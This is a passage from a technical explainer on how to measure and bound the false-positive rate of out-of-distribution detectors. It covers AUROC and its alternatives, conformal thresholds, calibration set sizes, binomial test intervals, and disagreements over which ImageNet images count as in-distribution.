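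They will therefore use a different threshold, with different error rates. PEDM set its alarm threshold to the highest score it had given to held-out fault-free data, which requires no fault data. At the highest severity in the example above, PEDM had an AUROC of almost 93%, but it took an average of 297 time steps to raise an alarm after the fault began. Only 334 steps remained at that point, and the average counts flights with no alarm as 334. The FPR95 of 17.0% corresponds to a much lower threshold, which the detector never used.

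Even a figure computed with in-distribution data as the positive class can depend on OOD data. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD set and chose ODIN's two settings to minimise how many of those images the detector failed to flag. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore decline to compare their results directly with ODIN's.

### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is also the detection rate averaged evenly over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, so the range from 90% to 95% counts as much as the range from 0% to 5%.

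In the worked example, the average detection rate is 68% for FPRs up to 5%. That range covers a twentieth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes about 3.4 of the 91 percentage points of AUROC. Thresholds that flag more than half of ID inputs contribute about 48, so more than half of the AUROC comes from thresholds that hardly anyone would use.

A reader can't convert an AUROC into an FPR without knowing more about the scores. Suppose 94% of OOD inputs score higher than every ID input, and the other 6% score lower than every ID input, perhaps because they look like especially typical training images. The AUROC is then 94%, and the ID-positive FPR95 is only 6%. But the OOD-positive FPR95 is 100%, because to catch 95% of the OOD inputs the detector would have to flag some of the lowest-scoring ones, and every ID input scores higher than those.

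### The area under the threshold curve

AUROC doesn't measure how much error in the threshold a detector can tolerate, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed another metric that rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the FPR and the miss rate at every threshold in that range. A perfect detector has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative one has an AUTC of 0.5.

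For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the FPR curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss-rate curve equals 1 minus the average OOD score. This gives a simpler formula:

AUTC = ½ × (1 − (average OOD score − average ID score))

AUTC therefore measures the distance between the average ID and OOD scores, and it doesn't determine the FPR at any threshold. It also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the average ID score is 0.3 and the average OOD score is 0.7, so the AUTC is 0.30. Halving every score and the threshold raises the AUTC to 0.40, even though the detector still flags the same inputs.

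The area under the FPR curve, which they recommend reporting separately, is easy to mistake for an error rate. In their test, it was 45.17% for ODIN and 2.85% for SNGP, because ODIN gives ID images scores near the middle of the scale. Yet the two detectors had the same FPR at the threshold taken from ID scores, and at the threshold taken from CIFAR-100 the FPR was 19.56% for ODIN and 16.22% for SNGP. The full curves are more useful than their areas because a reader can look up the FPR at a given threshold and see how quickly it changes nearby.

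### Corrections for small test sets

Every metric so far is calculated from a limited number of inputs, so its value depends partly on chance. Novello and colleagues studied the chance variation that comes from the ID sample. They took more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers as ID data and divided them into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. From each set they derived a rule with a target FPR of 10%, using conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the calibration scores. They measured the realized FPR on the remaining 520,000 or so photographs. It varied around 10% from one set to the next, closely matching the theory, which predicts a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

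An evaluator with only one set can't tell whether it gives a rate that is too high or too low. Novello and colleagues therefore replace the measured FPR with a higher figure, FPR⁺, which satisfies

P(true FPR ≤ FPR⁺ at every threshold) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The simplest correction they describe adds the same margin to every measured FPR, √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) for *n* ID inputs. With δ at 1%, the margin is 1.7 percentage points for 9,000 inputs and 5.1 for 1,000. A fixed margin is large compared with an FPR of 1% or 5%, so they prefer corrections that shrink at low FPRs.

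Novello and colleagues use the corrected FPR in the usual formulas and call the results the conformal AUROC and the conformal FPR95. With δ at 1%, the correction lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 from 87.7% to 86.6% and raised its FPR95 from 53.6% to 55.8%, when tested with OOD images similar to the training data. They note that new methods are often reported as the best on such benchmarks by a fraction of a percentage point. The correction can be much larger on small datasets. In ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection tasks, one detector's AUROC on fraud data fell from 0.91 to 0.63 with δ at 5%.

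The paper states that losing one or two points of AUROC gives 99% confidence that the FPR is "not overestimated". This looks like a slip, because the inequality guards against underestimating the FPR.

The correction covers only chance variation in the ID sample. It treats the measured detection rate as exact, so a conformal FPR95 still uses a threshold estimated from a finite OOD set. It also assumes that future ID inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, by contrast, treats the ID threshold as fixed for its ID-positive FPR95 and calculates the uncertainty from having only 655 OOD images, which is at most 3.9 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. FPR95 varied more than this between OOD datasets, with a spread of 12.7 to 16.4 points.

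### Tables that give the realized rate

A table can report false positives directly by listing the target FPR, the realized FPR on separate ID data and the detection rate. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this for handwritten digits. A probabilistic circuit is a model that learns how likely different inputs are and can generate new ones. For a target FPR of 5%, the paper tabulates the realized FPRs of five methods on data generated by the circuit and on real held-out ID digits, followed by their detection rates.

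The first two figures separate two sources of error. A method that exceeds its target on the circuit's own data has a badly placed threshold. If it does worse on real digits, the circuit is probably an imperfect model of them. In the first row of one such table, the five methods' rates run from 3.8% to 8.4% on the circuit's data and from 4.6% to 10.0% on real digits, and every method's rate is higher on real digits. The method at 10.0% raises twice as many false alarms as intended, whereas an ID-positive FPR95 would have put its FPR at 5%.

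## Deciding which held-out inputs count as in-distribution

An evaluator's choice of which inputs count as ID can more than double the FPR. Suppose a clinic tests a detector on 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, 100 of which show ink marks. The detector flags 45 of the 900 plain photographs and 60 of the 100 inked ones. If the clinic counts inked photographs as ID, the FPR is 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5%. If it counts them as OOD, the FPR is 45 out of 900, or 5%, and the detection rate is 60%.

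Researchers who test detectors on ImageNet disagree in just this way about pictures that show a familiar object under new conditions.

### Counting shifted images as in-distribution

Zhang and colleagues run their ImageNet benchmark in two versions. In the standard version, the ID test set is 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. In the "full-spectrum" version, they leave the OOD sets alone and add three variants of ImageNet to the ID side:

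- ImageNet-C: 10,000 photographs with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at one of five severities
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes in other styles, such as drawings
- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes

They count these images as ID for the same reason they count the blurry dog, which is still a dog. They add that if a system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image, flagging these images wastes any ability the classifier has to classify them correctly.

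Detectors score much lower in the full-spectrum version. With ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on OOD images that are hard to tell from ImageNet, and from 85.2% to 72.3% on easier ones. Most detectors lost more than 10% on the hard images. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into groups during training, lost the least, dropping from 72.9% to 66.2%.

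For the shifted images alone, AUROC is lower still, at slightly below chance. AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, so the figure for the enlarged ID set is a weighted average of the figures for its two parts. Standard images make up 47% of the set and have an AUROC of 76.0%, so the shifted images must have an AUROC of about 47% for the whole set to average 60.8%. A shifted picture of a known object is therefore slightly more likely than not to get a higher OOD score than a picture of an unknown object.

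### Counting shifted images as OOD

Other researchers want a detector to flag the same pictures. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 as OOD because such shifts can make a network's predictions unreliable. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also count ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as OOD, because accuracy degrades when test data differ from training data.

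The choice of which inputs count as in-distribution affects which detectors researchers build. Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted images largely overlap with ordinary ones in the last layer of an image network but separate more clearly in earlier layers, where they cluster by type of corruption. Their detector therefore uses several layers, which raised its AUROC on every dataset they tried. Under full-spectrum rules, which count corrupted images as in-distribution, the added sensitivity would produce false positives.

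Mondal and colleagues report that maximum softmax probability distinguishes ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 80.5%. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images flags about a third of ImageNet-R. Those ImageNet-R flags are correct detections in their test, but they would be false positives in a full-spectrum test, which treats ImageNet-R as in-distribution.

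The same behaviour can therefore make a detector look good in one test and hurt it in the other. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran the full-spectrum test with ResNet-50, which Mondal and colleagues also used. The table combines results from the two papers for four detectors. The energy score is computed from all the logits, the nearest-neighbour score is the distance to similar training images in feature space, and GradNorm is the size of a gradient computed from the classifier's output. The first two columns are averages over the same five OOD sets.

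| Detector | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, shifted images count as ID | AUROC, ImageNet-R counts as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.6% | 67.7% | 80.5% |
| Energy score | 84.0% | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.6% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| GradNorm | 83.3% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

In the standard test, the four detectors are within three points of each other. Their rankings in the last two columns are opposite. Not every detector shows this reversal. ASH, which edits the network's activations before scoring, does well in both tests.

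### What the flag is for

The classifier's accuracy supports the case for flagging shifted images. Zhang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.2% of the standard images but only 54.4% of the enlarged ID set, which has 95,000 images. Since 50,000 of these are shifted, its accuracy on the shifted images must be about 35%, so someone who relies on the labels would want a warning about most of those images.

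The two camps are designing detectors for different purposes. If a biologist uses flags to find photographs that may show a species missing from the list, a flag on a blurry picture of a listed species is a false positive. But a radiologist may use flags to decide which scans to read personally because the software may be wrong, and flagging a blurry scan can then be correct. Even for this purpose, some flags are unhelpful, since about a third of the shifted ImageNet images get a correct label and flagging those takes up a reviewer's time without preventing an error.

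The case for flagging is weakest for ImageNet-V2. Mondal and colleagues compared 21 detectors, and none reached an AUROC of 59% on it. They count this as a failure to detect a shift, but a developer whose users take ordinary photographs would probably prefer a detector that barely reacts to new ones.

### Shifted images on both sides

In the full-spectrum test, only the ID side gains shifted images, so an unusual style wrongly suggests that an image is OOD. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) removes this imbalance. It splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes and puts closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. It then adds images from the same three variants to both sides, placing each image on the side its class belongs to.

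They tested nine methods based on CLIP, a model that compares images with written descriptions. Adding the shifted images lowered the AUROC of all nine by between 3.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The best method fell from 81.0% to 75.1%, and the ranking hardly changed. These drops are smaller than most in the full-spectrum test, perhaps because style no longer points to the wrong answer, but the models and OOD images also differ between the two tests. False positives alone can't explain the drops, because the OOD images changed too when the shifted images were added.

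Noda and colleagues also built tests with shifts that a real user might meet. In one, photographs from automatic wildlife cameras count as ID if they show known species at new camera locations. In another, satellite images count as ID if they show known types of building or land use in different years. Every method had an AUROC between 51% and 57% on the satellite images. This test has no version without the shift, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the change of year.

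### In-distribution objects in OOD test sets

Even with an agreed definition, some test images are on the wrong side. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, define an image as OOD for ImageNet if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets in common use and found many that failed this definition:

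| OOD test set | Share of images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the benchmark's OOD images come from categories that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" in Places, which overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". Others contain an ImageNet object by chance, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the benchmark records a miss. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is OOD, with oranges behind it, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong classifier identified the oranges with high confidence, so its detector accepted the image and was marked wrong. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and its detector was counted as correct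 because it flagged the image.

On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed misses contained ImageNet objects. Removing such images improved the Species result by 25.6% for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* repeats the comparison with EVA02-L, a much stronger classifier, and the best of 21 detectors for each set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the average miss rate over 11 OOD sets was 22.6% before cleaning and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On Species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

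A weakness of the object-based definition is that it may count images as ID that look quite unlike the training data, such as a landscape with a small known object in one corner. A detector that followed the definition perfectly would accept the 59.5% of Places images that contain an ImageNet object. The best detector with EVA02-L accepted only 25.3% of the whole set, so it must have flagged more than half of the images with an ImageNet object. The same threshold flagged only 5% of ordinary ImageNet images. An evaluator who counts Places images with an ImageNet object as ID should therefore expect a much higher FPR on them than on ordinary ImageNet images.

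Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean OOD set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image by hand, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and discarded any doubtful case. They also excluded any category that fits even one keyword of an ImageNet class. For example, they left out Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class lists "orangutan" as a keyword, even though it also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species.

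### OOD images in ImageNet's validation set

The opposite mistake, including OOD images in an ID test set, directly raises the measured FPR because every OOD image the detector correctly flags counts as a false positive.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* starts from an earlier project, ReImageNet, whose annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They left 2,597 without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". The new study gave its own annotators five kinds of evidence about each of these images:

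- a description written by GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators independently labelled each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call an image OOD, they had to name the object and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the image. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached agreement. One image judged OOD showed a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

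The annotators found 655 OOD images, returned 962 to the ID set and left 980 as ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet's classes, 197 contained an ImageNet object, so deleting all 474 would have removed many valid ID images.

The 655 images are hard to detect. People had accepted them as examples of ImageNet classes when the dataset was made, so they tend to resemble those classes, and they came from the same collection process as the ID images. The study tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each, using thresholds that flagged 5% of the ID images. The best classifier-detector pair flagged 35.6% of the 655 images, and the best detector on ResNet-50 flagged 19.8%.

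Detectors based on vision-language models did better when they could also compare an image with names of things outside ImageNet. With about 19,600 such names, generated by a language model, the best detector flagged 48.7% of the 655 images. It flagged 94% when the researchers supplied the correct names for the objects in those images. The model could evidently distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes when given the right names, but a deployed detector wouldn't have those names.

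### The effect on the measured FPR

After removing the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones, 48,365 ID images remain. A threshold that flags 5% of them flags 2,418. If the 655 OOD images are still in the test set and the detector flags 35.6% of them, that adds 233. The measured FPR is then

(2,418 + 233) / (48,365 + 655) = 5.4%

The error is small at this threshold, but it grows in relative terms as the target falls. It also grows as detectors improve. The table gives the measured FPR for three true rates, both if the detector flags 35.6% of the 655 OOD images and if it flags all of them.

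| True FPR on the 48,365 ID images | Measured, 35.6% of OOD images flagged | Measured, all OOD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The lower rows are partly hypothetical, since today's detectors would flag fewer of the OOD images at such strict thresholds, but they show that even a perfect detector could appear to exceed a 1% target, because OOD images make up 1.3% of the combined set. A 1% target allows only 490 flags among the 49,020 images. If a detector gave all 655 OOD images the highest scores, a threshold set on this data would flag 490 of them, miss the other 165, and flag no ID images.

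If the evaluator also uses the contaminated set to choose the threshold, the measured FPR is 5% by construction, and contamination makes the true rate lower. For the detector that flags about a third of the OOD images, the true rate would be roughly 4.6%.

Leaving out the 980 ambiguous images may instead bias the rate downward. Some are too degraded to judge or contain no clear object, and a deployed classifier will receive similar images. If a detector flagged 30% of the 980, counting them as in-distribution would raise a 5% FPR to 5.5%.

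### Declaring the population and auditing it

The evaluator should write down which inputs count as in-distribution before looking at any scores. For the skin clinic, the definition could be "photographs of moles from our two cameras, taken by our staff, including photographs with ink marks or slight blur, but not photographs of other skin conditions". The evaluator should decide separately whether to include each kind of shift, such as ink or blur. If the clinic waits until it has seen 60 of the 100 inked photographs flagged, it will be tempted to call ink OOD and report a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 10.5%.

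The declaration should also give the proportion of each kind of input. At the same threshold, the clinic's FPR would be 21.5% if 30% of its photographs had ink marks. More than half of the ID images in the full-spectrum ImageNet test are shifted, a proportion few real users would see, so its overall figures don't predict the false-alarm rate for most users.

Someone should look at the flagged ID inputs after scoring. In the ImageNet example, 233 of the 2,651 flagged images (8.8%) are actually OOD, compared with 0.9% of the accepted images. A random sample of 300 flagged images would contain about 26 OOD images, enough to show that the test set needs cleaning.

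Auditing flagged inputs can bias the test, because each one that the reviewer reclassifies as OOD lowers the measured false-positive rate. A false-positive test should include odd but genuine ID inputs. For example, Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several known objects often get low confidence, and removing them would hide a real fault. Reviewers should therefore see flagged and accepted inputs mixed together, without the scores, and judge them against the written declaration. The rules used for *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, with two independent judgements and a separate category for ambiguous cases, are a good model.

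The evaluator should then report the FPR before and after cleaning, with the number of inputs removed and the reason for each removal. In the ImageNet example, removing 655 images lowers the FPR from 5.4% to 5.0%, and the evaluator reports the 980 ambiguous images on a separate line. If cleaning had lowered the FPR to 2%, readers would have good reason to ask for the removed images.

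## Setting a threshold and measuring its false-positive rate

Suppose a clinic has 52,000 photographs that fit its declared definition of in-distribution. It can set a threshold and measure the FPR in three steps:

1. Fit the score on 50,000 of the photographs.
2. Score another 1,000 photographs, the calibration set, and use those scores to set the threshold.
3. Leave the threshold alone, score the last 1,000 photographs and count the flags.

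The clinic should split the photographs by patient, assigning each patient at random to one set. Two pictures of the same mole are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test set, the test picture will look more typical than a new patient's would, and the measured FPR will be too low.

### Thresholds from training data

The clinic could avoid setting aside 1,000 photographs by setting the threshold on the training data, but the detector fits those photographs better than new ones, so the FPR on new photographs would exceed the target. For example, suppose an input has 768 features that follow a normal distribution around a single mean, and the detector estimates the mean and covariance from 50,000 examples. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is then 768 for the training examples and 780 for new inputs. These distances have a standard deviation of only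 about 40, so a threshold that 5% of the training examples exceed would flag about 9.5% of new inputs. With 5,000 training examples, a threshold set the same way would flag about 95%.

Balachandran set thresholds on training data with a target FPR of 10% and got an average FPR of 19.4% over 96 settings, which used networks for images, text and documents. Across families of networks, the FPR ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the target. Thresholds set on held-out ID data gave an average FPR of 10.0%.

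Balachandran attributes the excess to drift, a difference between the training data and the ID test data. Correcting the mean of the features didn't help, but correcting both the mean and the variance removed about 75% of the excess. These results don't establish the cause, because a covariance matrix that fits the training data too closely would produce much the same pattern. Calibrating on any held-out sample from the training source would correct for overfitting, but if the data have drifted, the calibration inputs must come from the same source as the inputs the detector will receive.

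The calibration set can also include training data. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calibrated on 5,000 images from the dataset used to train their networks. They computed class means and covariances from 45,000 other images, but the networks' pre-training may have included the 5,000 calibration images.

### The conformal p-value

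Conformal prediction gives a rule for placing the threshold that works with any score. In its original form, the method adds each new input to the training data and recalculates every score, which is slow. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, use the cheaper version, which fits the score once and compares new inputs with a separate calibration set. For *n* calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

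p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means few calibration inputs look as unusual as the new one. The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the target FPR. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, it flags an input if no more than 49 calibration scores are at least as high, because 50/1,001 is just under 5% and 51/1,001 is just over. The threshold is therefore the 50th-highest calibration score, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

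The proof needs only the ranks of the scores. Put the new score together with the *n* calibration scores and rank all n + 1 of them. Suppose the new input is ID and the scores are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The p-value is then equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down,

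P(p ≤ α) = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

For the clinic, this is 50/1,001, or 4.995%. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they make false positives rarer. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how well the score separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, and leaving it out noticeably raises the FPR when the calibration set is small. With 20 calibration inputs, a threshold at the second-highest score is exceeded by one calibration score in 20, but a new ID input has a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding it, so the FPR averages 9.5%. The conformal rule puts the threshold at the highest score, which gives an average FPR of 4.8%.

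With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything at a target false-positive rate of 5%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%.

Independent random draws from one source are exchangeable, but photographs taken in January and June may not be if the clinic changed its lighting in March. An evaluator can also break exchangeability by treating calibration inputs differently from new ones. For example, the iDECODe detector applies random transformations, such as rotations, to an input and adds up the errors in the network's response. Kaur and colleagues' proof that the FPR stays below the target relies on drawing these transformations independently, and from the same distribution, for calibration and new inputs. The bound applies only to the full mix of inputs, so a clinic that wants a 5% FPR for each of its cameras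 must calibrate each one separately.

### The rate for one calibration set

The conformal bound on the FPR holds on average over both new inputs and calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with many researchers who each collect their own data. Their average FPR is at most α, but a researcher with an unlucky calibration set can have a rate above α on every future batch of inputs.

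Magesh and colleagues therefore regard guarantees of this kind, including iDECODe's, as too weak for deployment. Two of them, Jha and Roy, had also worked on iDECODe. The group adds that a developer can't use the average bound to work out how large the calibration set should be.

The rate for a single calibration set has a known distribution if the scores are continuous. For each calibration input, take the share of the ID population that would score higher. Across a random sample, these shares behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *l*th-highest calibration score, where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, and the realized FPR is the share of the population above it. The realized FPR is therefore the *l*th-smallest of *n* such random numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

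realized FPR ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l)

Across calibration sets, the false-positive rate has mean l/(n + 1) and standard deviation roughly √(α(1 − α)/n). The table shows the spread for a 5% target. The last column excludes the calibration sets with the lowest and highest 5% of rates.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the realized FPR | Middle 90% of realized FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
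| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.7% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A lower target FPR requires more calibration data. Bates and colleagues note that the spread of the FPR across calibration sets, relative to the target α, is approximately proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a 1% target, about 3% of calibration sets still give an FPR above 1.5%. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target takes roughly 2,000 calibration inputs for a target of 5%, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

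### Lowering the cutoff

A clinic that wants to be 90% sure that its own FPR is at most 5% can raise the threshold by choosing a smaller *l*. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, give an algorithm that searches for the largest *l* whose beta distribution gives at least a 90% probability that the FPR is within the limit. The same method works for other confidence levels.

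With 1,000 calibration inputs, *l* drops from 50 to 41, and the FPR averages 4.1%. With 10,000, *l* drops from 500 to 472, and the FPR averages 4.7%. With 100, *l* drops from 5 to 2, and the FPR averages 2.0%.

The detector also catches fewer OOD inputs at the higher threshold. Suppose again that ID and OOD scores follow two bell curves of equal width and that the AUROC is 95%. The detection rate then falls from about 75% to 72% with 1,000 calibration inputs, and to about 61% with 100.

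This method covers one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues give a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so an evaluator can look at the whole curve of possible FPRs before picking one. They replace each conformal p-value with a larger one. One version of this adjustment uses the generalized Simes inequality. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

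The older Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality also covers all thresholds, but it adds the fixed margin that Novello and colleagues describe, √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), to every p-value. With 1,000 inputs and δ at 10%, the margin is 0.039, so the smallest p-value becomes 0.040. Bates and colleagues print "> 0.1" for this value, which doesn't match their formula.

The next table compares thresholds for a 5% limit with 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence. The detection rates assume the same two bell curves.

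| Rule | Threshold among calibration scores | Average FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal rule, average guarantee only | 50th highest | 5.0% | 75% |
| Beta distribution, one target fixed in advance | 41st highest | 4.1% | 72% |
| Simes adjustment, all thresholds at once | 33rd highest | 3.3% | 69% |
| DKW inequality, all thresholds at once | 11th highest | 1.1% | 51% |

The last two rows don't help an evaluator who has already fixed the target. With 200 calibration inputs, the DKW margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the inequality can't guarantee a 5% limit at any threshold. With 100,000 inputs, the margin is only 0.4 points, which is tolerable for a 5% limit but too large to guarantee a 0.1% limit.

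Combining several scores calls for stricter cutoffs. If a detector flagged an input whenever any of eleven independent p-values fell to 10% or below, it would flag 69% of ID inputs. Magesh and colleagues sort the *K* p-values of an input and flag it if, for some *i*, the *i*th smallest is at most

αi / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum in C accounts for any dependence between the scores, and ε accounts for chance variation in the calibration set. With eleven scores, a 10% target and ε set to 1, a single p-value must be 0.15% or lower to flag an input by itself. The paper's formula then requires about 10,600 calibration inputs for 90% confidence. Magesh and colleagues used half that many, but the formula is a worst-case bound, and their measured FPRs stayed within the theoretical limit for both ID datasets and both networks.

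### Measuring the realized rate

These guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set and that the evaluator has made no mistakes. The test set checks both assumptions to the extent that it resembles the inputs the detector will receive. Since the threshold is now fixed, the number of flagged test inputs follows a binomial distribution.

An exact binomial interval contains every FPR reasonably compatible with the number of inputs flagged. If the detector flags 50 of 1,000 test inputs, the 95% interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. The chance of 50 or fewer flags would be about 2.5% if the true rate were 6.5%, and the chance of 50 or more would be about 2.5% if it were 3.7%.

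Before running the test, the clinic should also allow for chance variation in the calibration set. If the true false-positive rate were exactly 5%, a test on 1,000 in-distribution inputs would produce between about 37 and 64 flags 95% of the time. But a threshold calibrated on 1,000 inputs may have a true rate somewhat above or below 5%, which widens the range to about 32 to 70. A count of 67 is therefore no evidence that the clinic's procedure is faulty, although it does suggest that this threshold flags more than 5% of in-distribution inputs.

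A small test set is enough to reveal that a detector's FPR is far above its target. If a detector with a 10% target had a true FPR of 19.4%, as in Balachandran's experiment, it would flag about 39 of 200 test inputs. The 95% interval would run from roughly 14% to 26%, well above the target.

Showing that a rate is low takes more data. If the true FPR is 1%, the chance of no false alarms in *m* independent inputs is 0.99 to the power *m*, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 299. An evaluator who tests 299 inputs and gets no false alarms can say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. One false alarm raises the requirement to 473 inputs, and two raise it to 628. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 inputs with no false alarms.

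These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 inputs without a flag. An evaluator should also make the test set large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters between the true FPR and the limit. For example, an 80% chance of showing that a detector with a true FPR of 5% is below 6% requires about 3,300 inputs.

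All of these counts assume that the inputs are independent. If 1,000 photographs come from 50 patients, and each patient's photographs tend to get similar scores, the test may estimate the false-positive rate little more precisely than a test with 50 photographs.

If the measured rate is too high, the clinic can raise the threshold. But it has then used the test photographs for calibration, so it needs a new test set to measure the new rate.

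Published results often don't use separate calibration data to set the threshold. Reehorst and Schniter prove a guarantee for thresholds set on validation data, but in their experiments they choose thresholds on the test set to give a 5% FPR. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, with detectors that look for unsafe content in the internal activations of language models. They state that their results had no separate calibration step, and suggest using the DKW inequality with separate safe data in deployment.

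### Testing many inputs at once

An evaluator who screens a large batch may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the share of ID inputs flagged. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected proportion of flagged inputs that are ID. Unlike the FPR, it depends on how many OOD inputs the batch contains.

In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million inputs are OOD and the detector catches 95% of them. To keep the FDR at 10%, it could flag only about 106 of the 999,000 ID inputs, an FPR of 0.011%. A detector that uses conformal p-values would need more than 9,400 calibration inputs to flag anything at that level.

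The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cutoff based on the batch being tested. It sorts the p-values of the *m* new inputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. A batch with many low p-values therefore gets a higher cutoff. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 new inputs and an FDR target of 10%, the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none, because the smallest possible p-value is above the cutoff for any *k* below ten.

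Conformal p-values complicate this calculation because they all depend on one calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR below α on average over calibration sets.

The dependence between p-values invalidates Fisher's method, which combines many of them to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of batches containing only ID inputs does so on 20.5%. Bates and colleagues give a correction for this.

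They also tested FDR control on real data, repeatedly dividing each dataset into new training, calibration and test sets. On credit-card transactions with a 20% target, the FDR averaged 19.1%, but it was 22.8% or more in the worst tenth of divisions. Their adjusted p-values lowered the 22.8% to 20.2%, but also reduced the share of frauds detected from 67.9% to 61.1%. On a smaller dataset of digits, detection fell much further, from 41.7% to 9.6%.

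### Thresholds from an assumed distribution

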